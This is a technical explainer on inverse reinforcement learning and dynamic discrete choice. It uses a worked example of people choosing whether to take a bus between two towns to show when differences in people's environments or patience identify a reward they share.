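# Identifying a shared reward from differences in people's constraints and environments

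## Why does watching one person in one setting not reveal what they want?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wanted from a record of what they did over time. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that the two fields' researchers have different reasons for making this inference. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a policy that has no close precedent. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no direct evidence about the effects of a lower one. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated the lower tax. Machine-learning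 researchers mostly want a reward they can give to a machine. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips to recommend better routes.

In both fields, many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, and watching one person for longer in the same setting does not separate them. One remedy is to compare people who want the same thing but live in different circumstances, because a reward that explains one person's behaviour may fail to explain another's. What the comparison has to add depends on what a single person's behaviour leaves undetermined, which can be described exactly.

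### A person, two towns and a bus

Each morning Ana wakes up in town 1 or town 2, and the town she is in is her *state*. She then takes one of two *actions*, stay or travel. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each state tomorrow, given today's state and action. Ana's bus always runs, so travelling puts her in the other town the next morning with certainty, and staying leaves her where she is. States, actions and dynamics together make up her *environment*.

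Ana's *reward*, r(s,a), is the immediate worth to her of taking action a in state s. Suppose a day in town 2 is worth 1 to her and a day in town 1 is worth 0, whether or not she spends it packing for the bus. Each day of delay multiplies a reward's worth to her by her *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A higher γ means a more patient person. Ana's is 1/2, so a good day tomorrow counts half as much as a good day today, and one the day after counts a quarter as much. Her *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. An observer sees her policy but not her reward.

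If Ana always took the best action, she would leave town 1 at the first opportunity and never leave town 2. People are rarely that consistent, and the standard model allows for it. Someone is *soft-optimal* (the word is the one that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use) if they choose better actions more often, according to these three equations:

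Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

Here s' is tomorrow's state and E averages over the dynamics. The *temperature* λ sets how random the person's choices are. Near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and at a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely. Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and carrying on as usual afterwards. V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s before choosing, and it exceeds the Q of the best action by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

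Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the randomness in Ana's choices differently. Economists assume she always does what is best for her that morning, but has passing whims that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers assume she has a mild taste for varying her choices, which they model by adding a bonus for randomness to her reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with the usual distribution of whims, both explanations lead to identical equations, so no record of behaviour can decide between them. Behaviour also cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) therefore follows common practice and sets the temperature to 1, so that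 reward is measured in units of temperature. We also set Ana's temperature, λ, to 1.

Ana can reach the same two towns tomorrow from either town, so the values of the two towns differ only by today's reward, which gives V(2) − V(1) = 1. In town 1, travelling and staying give the same reward today, but travelling takes her to a town worth 1 more, an advantage of 0.5 after discounting by half. She therefore travels with probability e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.622. In town 2, travelling is worse by 0.5, so she travels with probability 0.378.

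### One free number for every state

In the best case for the observer, only the reward r is unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, in a long enough record, action frequencies converge to the policy and next-state frequencies converge to the dynamics. We can therefore assume the observer knows both exactly, and we also assume that γ and λ are known.

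The second and third equations together say that λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and moving the reward to one side gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

with v equal to the person's long-run value V. Every reward that could lie behind the behaviour has this form. If the observer could find v, the reward would follow at once. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the policy carries no information about v whatever: choose any function v of the state, put it into the formula, and a person with the resulting reward behaves exactly as observed.

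To prove this, we pick arbitrary numbers v(s), define r by the formula, and test whether v is the long-run value of a person with this reward. If it is, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')]. The two discounted terms cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). When we substitute this into the third equation, the sum becomes exp(v(s)/λ) times the sum of the probabilities π(b|s), which is 1, so the equation returns v(s). Thus v solves the equations for long-run value, which have only one solution when γ is below 1 (Kang derives this from the fact that each round of discounting shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions). Therefore v is this person's long-run value, and the second equation gives back the policy π that the observer started from.

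Counting also shows that one person's policy in one setting doesn't determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which fixes the last one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

For Ana, n and k are both 2. The reward has four numbers, her behaviour supplies two, and two remain free. One of them is harmless: adding the same constant to the reward everywhere changes no decision, in this environment or in any other with the same discounting, and nobody hopes to recover it from choices alone. The other is the gap in long-run value between the towns, t = v(2) − v(1). Working through the formula, every reward that fits Ana's behaviour satisfies three conditions:

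- travelling from town 1 carries an immediate bonus over staying of 0.5 − t/2
- travelling from town 2 carries a bonus of t/2 − 0.5
- staying in town 2 beats staying in town 1 by 0.5 + t/2

The true value is t = 1, where both bonuses are zero and town 2 is better by 1. But t = 0 fits her behavior just as well. In that case she sees no long-run difference between the towns, so looking ahead gives her no reason to prefer either action. She leaves town 1 because she likes leaving it (a bonus of 0.5), and she mostly stays in town 2 because she dislikes leaving it. At t = 3, which also fits, she dislikes the trip to town 2 but makes it because she loves the town.

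The case t = 0, which sets v to zero, is always available. It leaves r = λ log π, a scaled logarithm of the policy, which van der Laan and colleagues single out as a particularly simple member of the set. This reward fits the behaviour whatever the discount factor, including γ = 0, so a person who plans can always be modelled as one who ignores the future. Cao and colleagues note that many popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly treat the observed person as myopic. These methods still reproduce the behaviour, but the reward they infer mixes what the person wants with how the person plans.

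An action can be attractive for what it gives now or for where it leads, and choice probabilities depend only on the sum of the two. The problem is worse if Ana always takes the best action instead of being soft-optimal. The observer then learns which action is better in each town but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit too, since it makes every action optimal. The problem also arises in settings larger than this two-state example, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the finite-state results to general state and action spaces.

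### Potential shaping, and the economists' version

Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')], a function of the current state minus its discounted expected value at the next state. Adding such a term to a reward, which is what the freedom in v allows, is called *potential shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to give a learning machine hints without changing what it ought to do. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) recounts, they proved that shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies.

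Suppose a benefactor pays Ana Φ(s) every morning for the town she wakes up in, and charges her γΦ(s') every evening for the town she is heading to. The next morning's payment, discounted by γ, exactly cancels the evening's charge. This happens every night, so over her whole life Ana is left with only Φ of the town she started in. She cannot change where she started, so the payments give her no reason to act differently.

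In their 1999 result, Ng, Harada and Russell allowed the reward to depend on the state the person actually arrives in. The shaping term then changes with the dynamics, so it cancels in every environment. If the reward r(s,a) depends only on state and action, the shaping term must be averaged over arrival states, using the dynamics of the environment where the observer watched the person. This average makes no difference in that environment, but it no longer cancels where the dynamics differ.

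Economists had already found the same ambiguity. John Rust stated in 1994 that dynamic choice models are in general not identified, meaning that different preferences fit the same data. Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) showed that an analyst has to supply the discount factor γ, the distribution of the person's whims, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Given those, exactly one set of preferences for the remaining actions fits the data, but different assumptions give a different set that fits equally well. The reference action leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues also found. Magnac and Thesmar's list is longer because they do not assume the observer knows γ or the form of the noise. They also credit Charles Manski with the economists' version of the myopic reading, in which any model of a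 person who plans can be replaced by one of a person who does not, without changing the data it generates. This is also why the discount factor cannot be inferred from such data without extra restrictions, a point on which *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) builds.

### What goes wrong when the bus stops

Every reward in the family predicts the same behaviour, so for some purposes the choice between them does not matter. Van der Laan and colleagues show that in the original environment all the fitting rewards agree on how much better one policy is than another. For example, if Ana starts in town 1, travelling every day beats never travelling by 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/3 under the true reward. Under the t = 0 reward, the daily amounts arrive at different moments (a bonus of 0.5 each time she leaves town 1), but the difference is again 2/3. Anyone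 who wants only to imitate Ana, or to rank policies in the original environment, can therefore use any reward in the family.

The agreement ends when the environment changes. Suppose the company cancels the bus, so that travelling now means walking to the stop with a suitcase and coming home again, and Ana knows this. Both actions now leave her where she was, so they lead to the same future rewards and differ only in the immediate bonus for travelling.

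| Gap t | Bonus for travelling from town 1 | Chance of travelling from town 1, bus running | Same, bus cancelled | Chance of travelling from town 2, bus running | Same, bus cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1 (true) | 0 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.378 | 0.731 |

The real Ana becomes indifferent and chooses at random with equal odds. The t = 0 Ana behaves as before, since the bus was never why she went. The t = 3 Ana mostly stays at home in town 1. All four rows fit the old data perfectly but predict very different behavior in the new situation.

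This is the practical point of the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as their reason for wanting the specific reward a person faces, although any reward that fits the behaviour would be enough for imitation. Researchers who model travel face the same problem. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on route and activity choice, choices reveal payoffs only relative to the dynamics, the options open to the traveller, the traveller's information and the assumptions about noise, and if a model omits part of the state, its reward can absorb people's beliefs or constraints. The t = 0 reward is a small example, because it represents the bus's reliability as a liking for departures.

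An observer can remove the ambiguity by making an assumption. If Ana's reward depends only on the town and never on the action, both bonuses must be zero, and her behaviour then implies t = 1. This assumption is correct for Ana, but it would be wrong for anyone who minds bus journeys, and no one could detect the mistake from a record like hers. Economists usually assume instead that one action, the anchor, has a known reward in every state, typically zero. Kang defends this as a normalization that fixes the level of the reward without restricting the preferences the model can represent. That seems fair for behaviour in the original environment, since any policy can be explained by some reward with a zero anchor. But the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that the step is not harmless once people plan ahead, and Ana's case is an example. Setting the reward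 for staying to zero in both towns forces 0.5 + t/2 = 0, so t = −1 instead of the correct value, 1. This is the first row of the table, in which town 2 has no appeal of its own and Ana walks to the stop 73% of the time when the bus is cancelled.

### Bringing in other people

The observer can't separate an action's immediate appeal from the appeal of its future consequences. An assumption can separate the two, and so can a second source of behaviour in which the immediate appeal is the same but the future consequences differ. Watching Ana before and after the cancellation would provide such a source, but a researcher can rarely change someone's environment and wait. Researchers can usually observe other people, though, some of whom already live in different environments.

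Combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity about the reward, an observation that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* credits to Cao and colleagues and, before them, to Kareem Amin and colleagues in 2017. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) names learning in different environments as one of two ways to deal with the ambiguity. The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same kinds of cell in different layouts. A reward learned in the first layout also works in the second, but one learned only in the second stays ambiguous even with unlimited feedback and can fail in the first.

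People's circumstances can differ in three ways relevant to Ana's problem. The first is *dynamics*. A neighbour with the same tastes might depend on a bus that often fails to turn up, so the same decision to travel is less likely to lead to a future in town 2. The second is *patience*. A neighbour with the same bus but a different discount factor gives that future a different weight. The third is the *choice set*, the options available at a given moment. Someone who has a car, or who has to pay a fare that Ana does not, makes comparisons that Ana never makes. Observing two people who differ in the right way can determine the value of t.

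All of this depends on the *shared-reward assumption*, which Ana's record alone cannot establish. The assumption is that the people compared have the same reward function, so any differences in their behaviour come from their circumstances. They must also use the same kind of planning to turn that reward into behaviour, which may not be true. If the neighbour likes buses less than Ana does, an observer who pools their choices will still be solving equations, but for a reward that neither of them has.

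## How do different environments pin down a reward that two people share?

Ben lives near Ana and has the same reward, discount factor and temperature. But his bus runs only half the time, so when he decides to travel, he wakes up the next morning in the other town with probability 1/2 and otherwise where he was.

Ben leaves town 1 with probability 0.583 and town 2 with probability 0.417, while Ana leaves them with probabilities 0.622 and 0.378. These are easier to compare as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of travelling to the chance of staying. Ana's log-odds of leaving town 1 are 1/2 and Ben's are 1/3. An observer who knows both policies and both bus services, and accepts that the two neighbours share a reward, can work out that reward.

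### Trying Ana's rewards on Ben

Ana's behaviour alone left a family of possible rewards, one for each value of t, the gap in long-run value between the towns. For each reward, the observer can calculate what someone with that reward and Ben's bus would do. The soft-optimal equations give that person's log-odds of leaving town 1 as 1/2 − t/6.

| Gap t in Ana's family | Ana's chance of leaving town 1 | Predicted chance for Ben |
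|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.622 | 0.661 |
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 1 (true) | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.500 |

Only t = 1 matches what Ben does. At t = 0, the bus's reliability doesn't affect the decision, so Ben would set out as often as Ana, but he sets out less often. At t = 3, the appeal of town 2 is the only reason to make the trip, so halving the chance of getting there would discourage Ben more than it does.

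### Solving for both people at once

Trial and error is practical here because only one number is unknown. With more states the observer needs a direct method, which the two towns are small enough to show in full. Ana's behaviour implied three conditions on the reward, each depending on t. Ben's behaviour implies the same three with different numbers. If u is his own gap in long-run value between the towns, then

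- travelling from town 1 carries an immediate bonus over staying of 1/3 − u/4
- travelling from town 2 carries a bonus of u/4 − 1/3
- staying in town 2 beats staying in town 1 by 1/3 + u/2

The gap u is divided by 4 in the travelling conditions because Ben has a 50% chance of reaching the other town and discounts the result by half.

If Ana and Ben have the same reward, their bonuses must be equal, and so must the advantage of staying in town 2. This gives two equations:

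1/2 − t/2 = 1/3 − u/4

1/2 + t/2 = 1/3 + u/2

Adding the equations eliminates t and leaves 1 = 2/3 + u/4, so u = 4/3. Putting this into the second equation gives t = 1. Both travelling bonuses are then zero, and a day in town 2 is worth 1 more than a day in town 1, which matches the true reward. When the company cancels the bus, the observer now correctly predicts that Ana will travel half the time.

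Ben's gap is larger than Ana's even though their rewards are identical. He is more likely to get stuck, so his current town matters more to him. Someone who compared only their long-run values would wrongly conclude that Ben likes town 2 more than Ana does.

We now know the reward except for a constant added to both towns' values, so it is *identified up to a constant*. The towns could be worth 0 and 1 a day, or 10 and 11, and no choices can reveal which.

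### The value-distinguishing condition

Cao and colleagues proved that the same method works for any finite number of states and actions, provided the two environments differ in the right way. Both people's behaviour has to fit the formula for the reward from the previous section, each with their own policy, value function, discount factor and dynamics. Since the reward is the same, the two versions of the formula must agree for every state s and action a:

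λ log π_A(a|s) + v_A(s) − γ_A E_A[v_A(s')] = λ log π_B(a|s) + v_B(s) − γ_B E_B[v_B(s')]

The observer knows the policies, discount factors and dynamics. Only the values v_A and v_B are unknown, and they enter the equation linearly, so subtracting one side from the other gives a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state. Once the observer has either person's values, the formula gives the reward.

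The system may still have many solutions. Any two of them differ by a pair of functions w_A and w_B for which

w_A(s) − γ_A E_A[w_A(s')] = w_B(s) − γ_B E_B[w_B(s')] for every state and action

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of the two functions to be constant. The left side is a potential-shaping term in Ana's environment, and the right side is one in Ben's. The rewards that fit one person's behaviour equally well form an *equivalence class*, and they differ only by such terms in that person's environment. The condition therefore means that Ana's and Ben's classes overlap only in the true reward plus or minus a constant.

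Ana and Ben's environments pass the test. Staying has the same result for both, so the equation for staying forces w_A and w_B to be equal. Travelling always takes Ana to the other town but takes Ben there only half the time, so the equation for travelling can hold only if the function has the same value in both towns.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two people's environments are value-distinguishing, then either no reward fits both policies or the reward that does is identified up to a constant. There may be no such reward because the equations can contradict each other, as they might if Ana and Ben wanted different things. The environments may differ in dynamics, as Ana's and Ben's do, or in discount factors. Kareem Amin and his co-authors had already recovered rewards by observing people in environments chosen for the purpose, but this theorem doesn't require anyone to design the environments,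 and two that happen to differ are typically enough.

### Counting independent equations

The definition covers every possible pair of functions, so it is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. They write the linear system as a matrix, with a row for each state and action and a column for each unknown value, and compute its *rank*, the number of rows that are independent of one another. For Ana and Ben the system looks like this:

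| Equation | v_A(1) | v_A(2) | v_B(1) | v_B(2) | Right-hand side, log(π_B/π_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in town 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0.100 |
| stay in town 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −0.066 |
| travel from town 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −3/4 | 1/4 | −0.066 |
| travel from town 2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0.100 |

The two travelling rows have the same sum as the two staying rows, so any one row can be computed from the other three, and the rank is 3.

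With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, here four. The rank is always lower than that, because adding a constant c to the reward raises each person's value by c/(1 − γ) in every state and changes neither policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. At any lower rank, there is a second way to change the values while keeping both policies the same, and it produces a reward that differs by more than a constant and still fits both people perfectly. Two states require a rank of 3, which Ana and Ben have, so their shared reward is identified up to a constant.

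The rows depend on one another, so the right-hand sides must obey the same relation. They do, since the difference 0.100 − 0.066 is the same for staying as for travelling. If they didn't, no shared reward could explain both neighbours.

The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so before watching anyone make a choice, an observer can check whether a comparison could ever identify the reward. A pair that barely passes may still give a very imprecise answer. Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition applies if the bonus for randomness takes another form, as long as it is strongly convex and smooth, because this changes only the right-hand side. The condition does not apply to people who always take the best action, or who do so except for occasional mistakes unrelated to the reward, because their behaviour does not provide the values needed for the right-hand side.

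### How often two people are enough

Two environments with dynamics picked at random almost always pass the rank test for identifying a shared reward, just as two lines drawn at random on a page are almost never parallel. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) makes this argument for competing firms, but it also covers a single person with at least two actions.

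Rolland and colleagues' first simulation used random dynamics and a random reward for 18 states and 5 actions, which gives 90 equations in 36 unknowns. The rank was 35, the highest possible, in all 100 runs, and their algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant. This result was expected from the mathematics, so the simulation is more a check on the method than evidence about real settings.

In the second, more structured simulation, a person moved up, down, left or right around a ten-by-ten grid. The intended move failed with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and the person then landed on a random neighbouring cell. The discount factor was 0.9 in both. The reward depended on both the cell and the action, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. Comparing the two people recovered this reward up to a constant, without assuming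 that only the cell mattered. Someone who watched one person and made that assumption would have got the reward wrong. As with Ana's and Ben's buses, the environments differed in how reliably actions worked, and here that difference was enough for 100 states.

Real environments, however, are not random draws. People who live near each other often face mostly the same dynamics. Suppose a train connects town 2 to a third town, so that each morning people can stay, go for the bus or go for the train. (Going for the train in town 1 or the bus in town 3 leaves them where they are.) The train always runs for both Ana and Ben. Ana's bus also always runs, but Ben's runs only half the time. Comparing them shows how they feel about towns 1 and 2 and about the bus, but not about town 3, because the train works identically for both. If both often take the train to town 3, they may like the town or they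 may like the ride, and the observer can't tell which, just as when watching Ana alone. The rank is 4, but identifying the reward with three states requires a rank of 5.

Adding a third neighbour, Cleo, can close the gap. She has the same bus as Ana, but her train runs half the time. For three people, Rolland and colleagues' condition requires a rank of 3|S| − 1, which is 8 here, and Ana, Ben and Cleo meet it. A third neighbour with the same bus and train as Ben would have added nothing. People need to differ in the consequences of the particular actions that the observer wants to understand. If everyone uses the same train, even a large sample never shows whether they enjoy it.

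Rolland and colleagues point out that the comparison can also be made with a single person, if the environment changes and the person adapts while their reward stays the same. They see this as especially relevant to economics and finance, where conditions change all the time.

### What no number of people can reveal

Some failures can't be fixed this way. Suppose the state in the two-towns example also includes the weather, which is either rain or sun. Tomorrow's weather depends only on today's weather, not on whether Ana takes the bus. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current value. An exogenous variable may still affect everything else. For instance, rain might make the bus less reliable.

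Now suppose Ana finds every rainy day worse by 5, wherever she is and whatever she does. Her choices don't change, because she will live through the same rainy days whether she travels or stays, and so loses the same amount either way. The same is true for Ben, Cleo, and someone in another country with a different climate. The observer can therefore add any number to the reward on rainy days and still fit everyone's behaviour.

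Rolland and colleagues prove this by constructing the extra solution. They take an exogenous variable with two values and raise one person's values by a constant whenever the variable has the second value. They then show that the other person's values can always be adjusted to keep every equation true, even if the variable follows different probabilities for that person. The rank is therefore less than 2|S| − 1. If the variable has more than two values, there is a free number for each of them. Adding people does not help, because each new person's values can be adjusted in the same way.

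This limitation is serious because exogenous variables are common. Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand, the weather, wildfires and stock-market fluctuations. Age is another, since it goes up every year whatever a person does. If age only changes the reward of every option by the same amount, comparing people's behaviour won't show whether they find being old worse than being young, however many people are compared.

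The impossibility covers only the part of the reward that depends solely on the weather. As long as today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's, comparing Ana with Ben can still show whether their preference for town 2 is stronger when it rains, because that preference affects when they travel.

The missing part doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as nobody can control the weather, but it matters a great deal if people gain control of it, for example by moving to a sunnier region. It also matters for questions of welfare, such as how much worse off people are in a wet year. Even the unknown constant is a problem for those questions because, as Liu and Lin note, a reward known up to a constant determines how someone will act in a specified new environment but not how well off they are in absolute terms.

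### Restricting the reward to known features

The observer can avoid the problem by assuming more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known *features*, which are measurable properties of a state and action. The observer then has to find one weight per feature instead of a separate number for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues add the weights to the linear system as further unknowns, and a similar rank test shows whether the two people's behaviour determines them.

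Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity, each with 20 possible levels, for a total of 400 states. Productivity drifts up and down by chance and is exogenous, meaning the firm can't affect it. The firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. They compared two such firms, one with productivity shocks of volatility 0.02 and the other with shocks of volatility 0.04.

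Without features, the comparison failed badly, with a rank of 552 when identification needed 799. Exogenous productivity explains only a small part of the shortfall. Its 20 levels leave 20 free numbers, one of which is the usual constant, so on its own it would have lowered the rank by 19. Another part arises because capital grows and wears out by the same rule in both firms, so a shaping term built from capital alone can't be detected in either. The same problem arose with Ana's and Ben's trains. The rest involves capital and productivity together. The two firms differ only in the size of their shocks, which is too small a difference to identify the reward without features.

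Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, the capital left after depreciation, and the amount invested. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. This gave 803 unknowns, two values for each of the 400 states plus three weights, and the rank was also 803. The algorithm recovered the reward exactly, including the constant that is usually left undetermined.

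Choices carry no information about the constant, so it could be recovered only because the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of output, capital and investment. No such sum is the same in every state, so the assumption rules out adding a constant to the reward. It also rules out adding a bonus for high productivity. The assumption was correct in the simulation, because Rolland and colleagues had built the reward from those three features, but nobody would know whether it was correct for a real firm. If the managers also disliked recessions for their own sake, an analyst using the three features would recover a reward that omitted this dislike but still fit the firm's behaviour perfectly.

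Features are still useful where the analyst has independent reasons to think they are the right ones. The first two here correspond to entries in a company's accounts, and profit is a reasonable guess at what a firm wants, but it is harder to think of an equally short list for a person.

### Predicting a third person without knowing the reward

Often the observer only needs to predict what people will do in a new environment, which can be possible even when the reward can't be identified. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalise* to a third if every reward that fits the behaviour observed in the first two also produces the right behaviour in the third, assuming the reward is the same there.

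In the three-town example, an observer who has watched only Ana and Ben cannot tell whether they like town 3 or the train ride. Dan then moves in, and his bus runs a quarter of the time. The observer can predict everything he will do, because the two explanations lead to different predictions only if the train becomes less reliable, and Dan's train always runs. Cleo's train runs half the time, so the explanations lead to different predictions for her, and the observer has no basis for choosing between them.

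The test for this is another count of independent equations. A third person's environment adds |S| unknowns to the system, that person's value in each state. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those values, and watching the third person would not narrow down the reward any further. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from the first two people generalises to the third in exactly this case. Any two rewards that fit the first two people differ by a shaping term in both of their environments. If the rank rises by |S|, this difference is also a shaping term in the third environment, so it doesn't affect behaviour there. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the first two people perfectly but predicts the wrong policy for the third. With three states, generalisation works for Dan, who raises the rank from 4 to 7, but not for Cleo, who raises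 it to 8.

In one simulation, Rolland and colleagues added wind to their grid. The wind blows in one of four directions, drawn at random at each step, and pushes the person one extra cell. The state now includes the wind direction, which gives 400 states. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of people would be enough to identify the reward. Observing more people, each with a different wind distribution, reduced the ambiguity only up to the fourth person. Predictions also became reliable at four people. For a wind distribution that none of the four had faced, the policy computed from the recovered reward matched the policy computed from the true reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the number four comes from the four wind directions.

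The other case is the investing firm without its features, where the rank of 552 left a large set of possible rewards. The two observed firms had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. Rolland and colleagues tested the recovered reward on a third firm with a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the larger of the two, and the condition for generalising held. The recovered reward was visibly wrong but still predicted the third firm's investment correctly. Capital follows the same rule in all three firms, so the part of the reward that depends on that rule stays hidden in the third firm too and doesn't affect the prediction. The prediction could fail if the rule changed, for example because a tax law altered how capital wears out on the books or a new machine altered how it wears out in fact. The size of a change in circumstances is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction will still hold.

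## Can differences in patience identify a reward, and must the patience be known?

Suppose the company repairs Ben's bus so that it always runs, like Ana's. Ben still shares her reward and temperature, but he is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.8 compared with her 0.5. They now face identical dynamics but still behave differently. Ana's log-odds of leaving town 1 are 0.5, as before, and Ben's are now 0.8, so he leaves with probability 0.690. In town 2, the log-odds of leaving are −0.5 for Ana and −0.8 for Ben.

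Patience changes how much the destination counts but has no effect on the appeal of the ride itself. In the two towns this takes a simple form:

log-odds of leaving town 1 = immediate bonus for travelling + discount factor × gap in long-run value between the towns

The gap happens to be the same for Ana and Ben, as the equations below confirm, so plotting their log-odds against their discount factors gives two points on a straight line whose slope is the gap. The line rises by 0.3 between discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, so the gap is 1. It reaches zero at a discount factor of zero, so the bonus is zero. A neighbour with the same reward who cared nothing about tomorrow would therefore leave town 1 half the time. We can infer this from Ana's and Ben's choices without observing such a neighbour.

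The full calculation works as it did for the unreliable bus. With t for Ana's gap and u for Ben's, the first equation says that travelling from town 1 carries the same bonus for both, and the second that staying in town 2 has the same advantage over staying in town 1:

0.5 − 0.5t = 0.8 − 0.8u

0.5 + 0.5t = 0.8 + 0.2u

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives t = u, and the first then becomes 0.3t = 0.3. Both gaps are 1, both travelling bonuses are zero, and town 2 is better by 1 a day, which is the true reward.

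### When a difference in patience is enough

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for two people who differ only in their discount factors. It follows from a change of variables. Let d(s) = v_A(s) − v_B(s) be the difference between the two people's long-run values, and let w(s) = γ_A v_A(s) − γ_B v_B(s) be the same difference after each person's discounting. With common dynamics, the requirement that both people have the same reward becomes

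d(s) − E[w(s')] = λ log π_B(a|s) − λ log π_A(a|s) for every state and action

The right-hand side is known. If we subtract the equation for one action from the equation for another in the same state, d cancels, leaving the effect of the choice of action on the expected value of w tomorrow. These comparisons determine w up to a constant, unless there is a non-constant function of the state whose expected value tomorrow no action can change. The equation then gives d, and the two definitions give v_A and v_B if the discount factors differ.

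We can check this using T_a, the table of next-state probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state. We subtract each other action's table from the first action's table, T_1, and stack the differences on top of one another. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank |S| − 1. In the two towns, travelling minus staying gives the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which have rank 1, as required.

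A difference in patience can reveal more about the reward than a difference in buses. In the three-town example, Ben's unreliable bus could not separate a liking for town 3 from a liking for the train. Patience changes the weight of every future consequence, including those of taking the train. With a difference in patience, the stacked table for that example has rank 2, which is enough for three states. A general dislike of rain remains hidden, as it does in any comparison.

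Rolland and colleagues point out that the same rank condition has already appeared as the condition for recovering a reward from one person's behaviour when the reward is known to depend only on the state. Observing a second person with different patience can therefore replace that assumption. An observer can learn that Ana and Ben are indifferent to bus rides by comparing their behaviour, instead of having to assume it.

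### A wrong discount factor fits just as well

The calculation so far assumes that the discount factors are known. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that Ben's is 0.6. Ben's sides of the two equations become 0.8 − 0.6u and 0.8 + 0.4u, and there is again exactly one solution, t = u = 3. In this solution, travelling is worth −1 from town 1 and +1 from town 2, and staying in town 2 is worth 2 more than staying in town 1. These are the rewards of the woman in the first table, who loves town 2 and hates the trip there. The solution is wrong even though it reproduces everything that Ana and Ben do.

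The analyst could not have detected the error from the data. The discount factors do not appear in the equation for d and w above. They matter only in the last step, when the observer converts d and w into each person's values. So if one pair of unequal factors fits two people with common dynamics, every other pair of unequal factors fits them equally well, each with its own reward. For Ana and Ben, the computed gap is 0.3 divided by the difference between the two assumed factors. The table keeps Ana's factor at its true value of 0.5.

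| Ben's assumed discount factor | Bonus for travelling from town 1 | Advantage of staying in town 2 over staying in town 1 | Ana's predicted chance of leaving town 1, bus cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | −1 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | no solution | no solution | no prediction |
| 0.6 | −1 | 2 | 0.269 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.531 |

Overstating the difference in patience does fairly little harm here, but understating it does a lot, because the analyst divides by that difference, which is small. An analyst who wrongly thinks Ben is the less patient one will conclude that town 2 is the worse place to stay.

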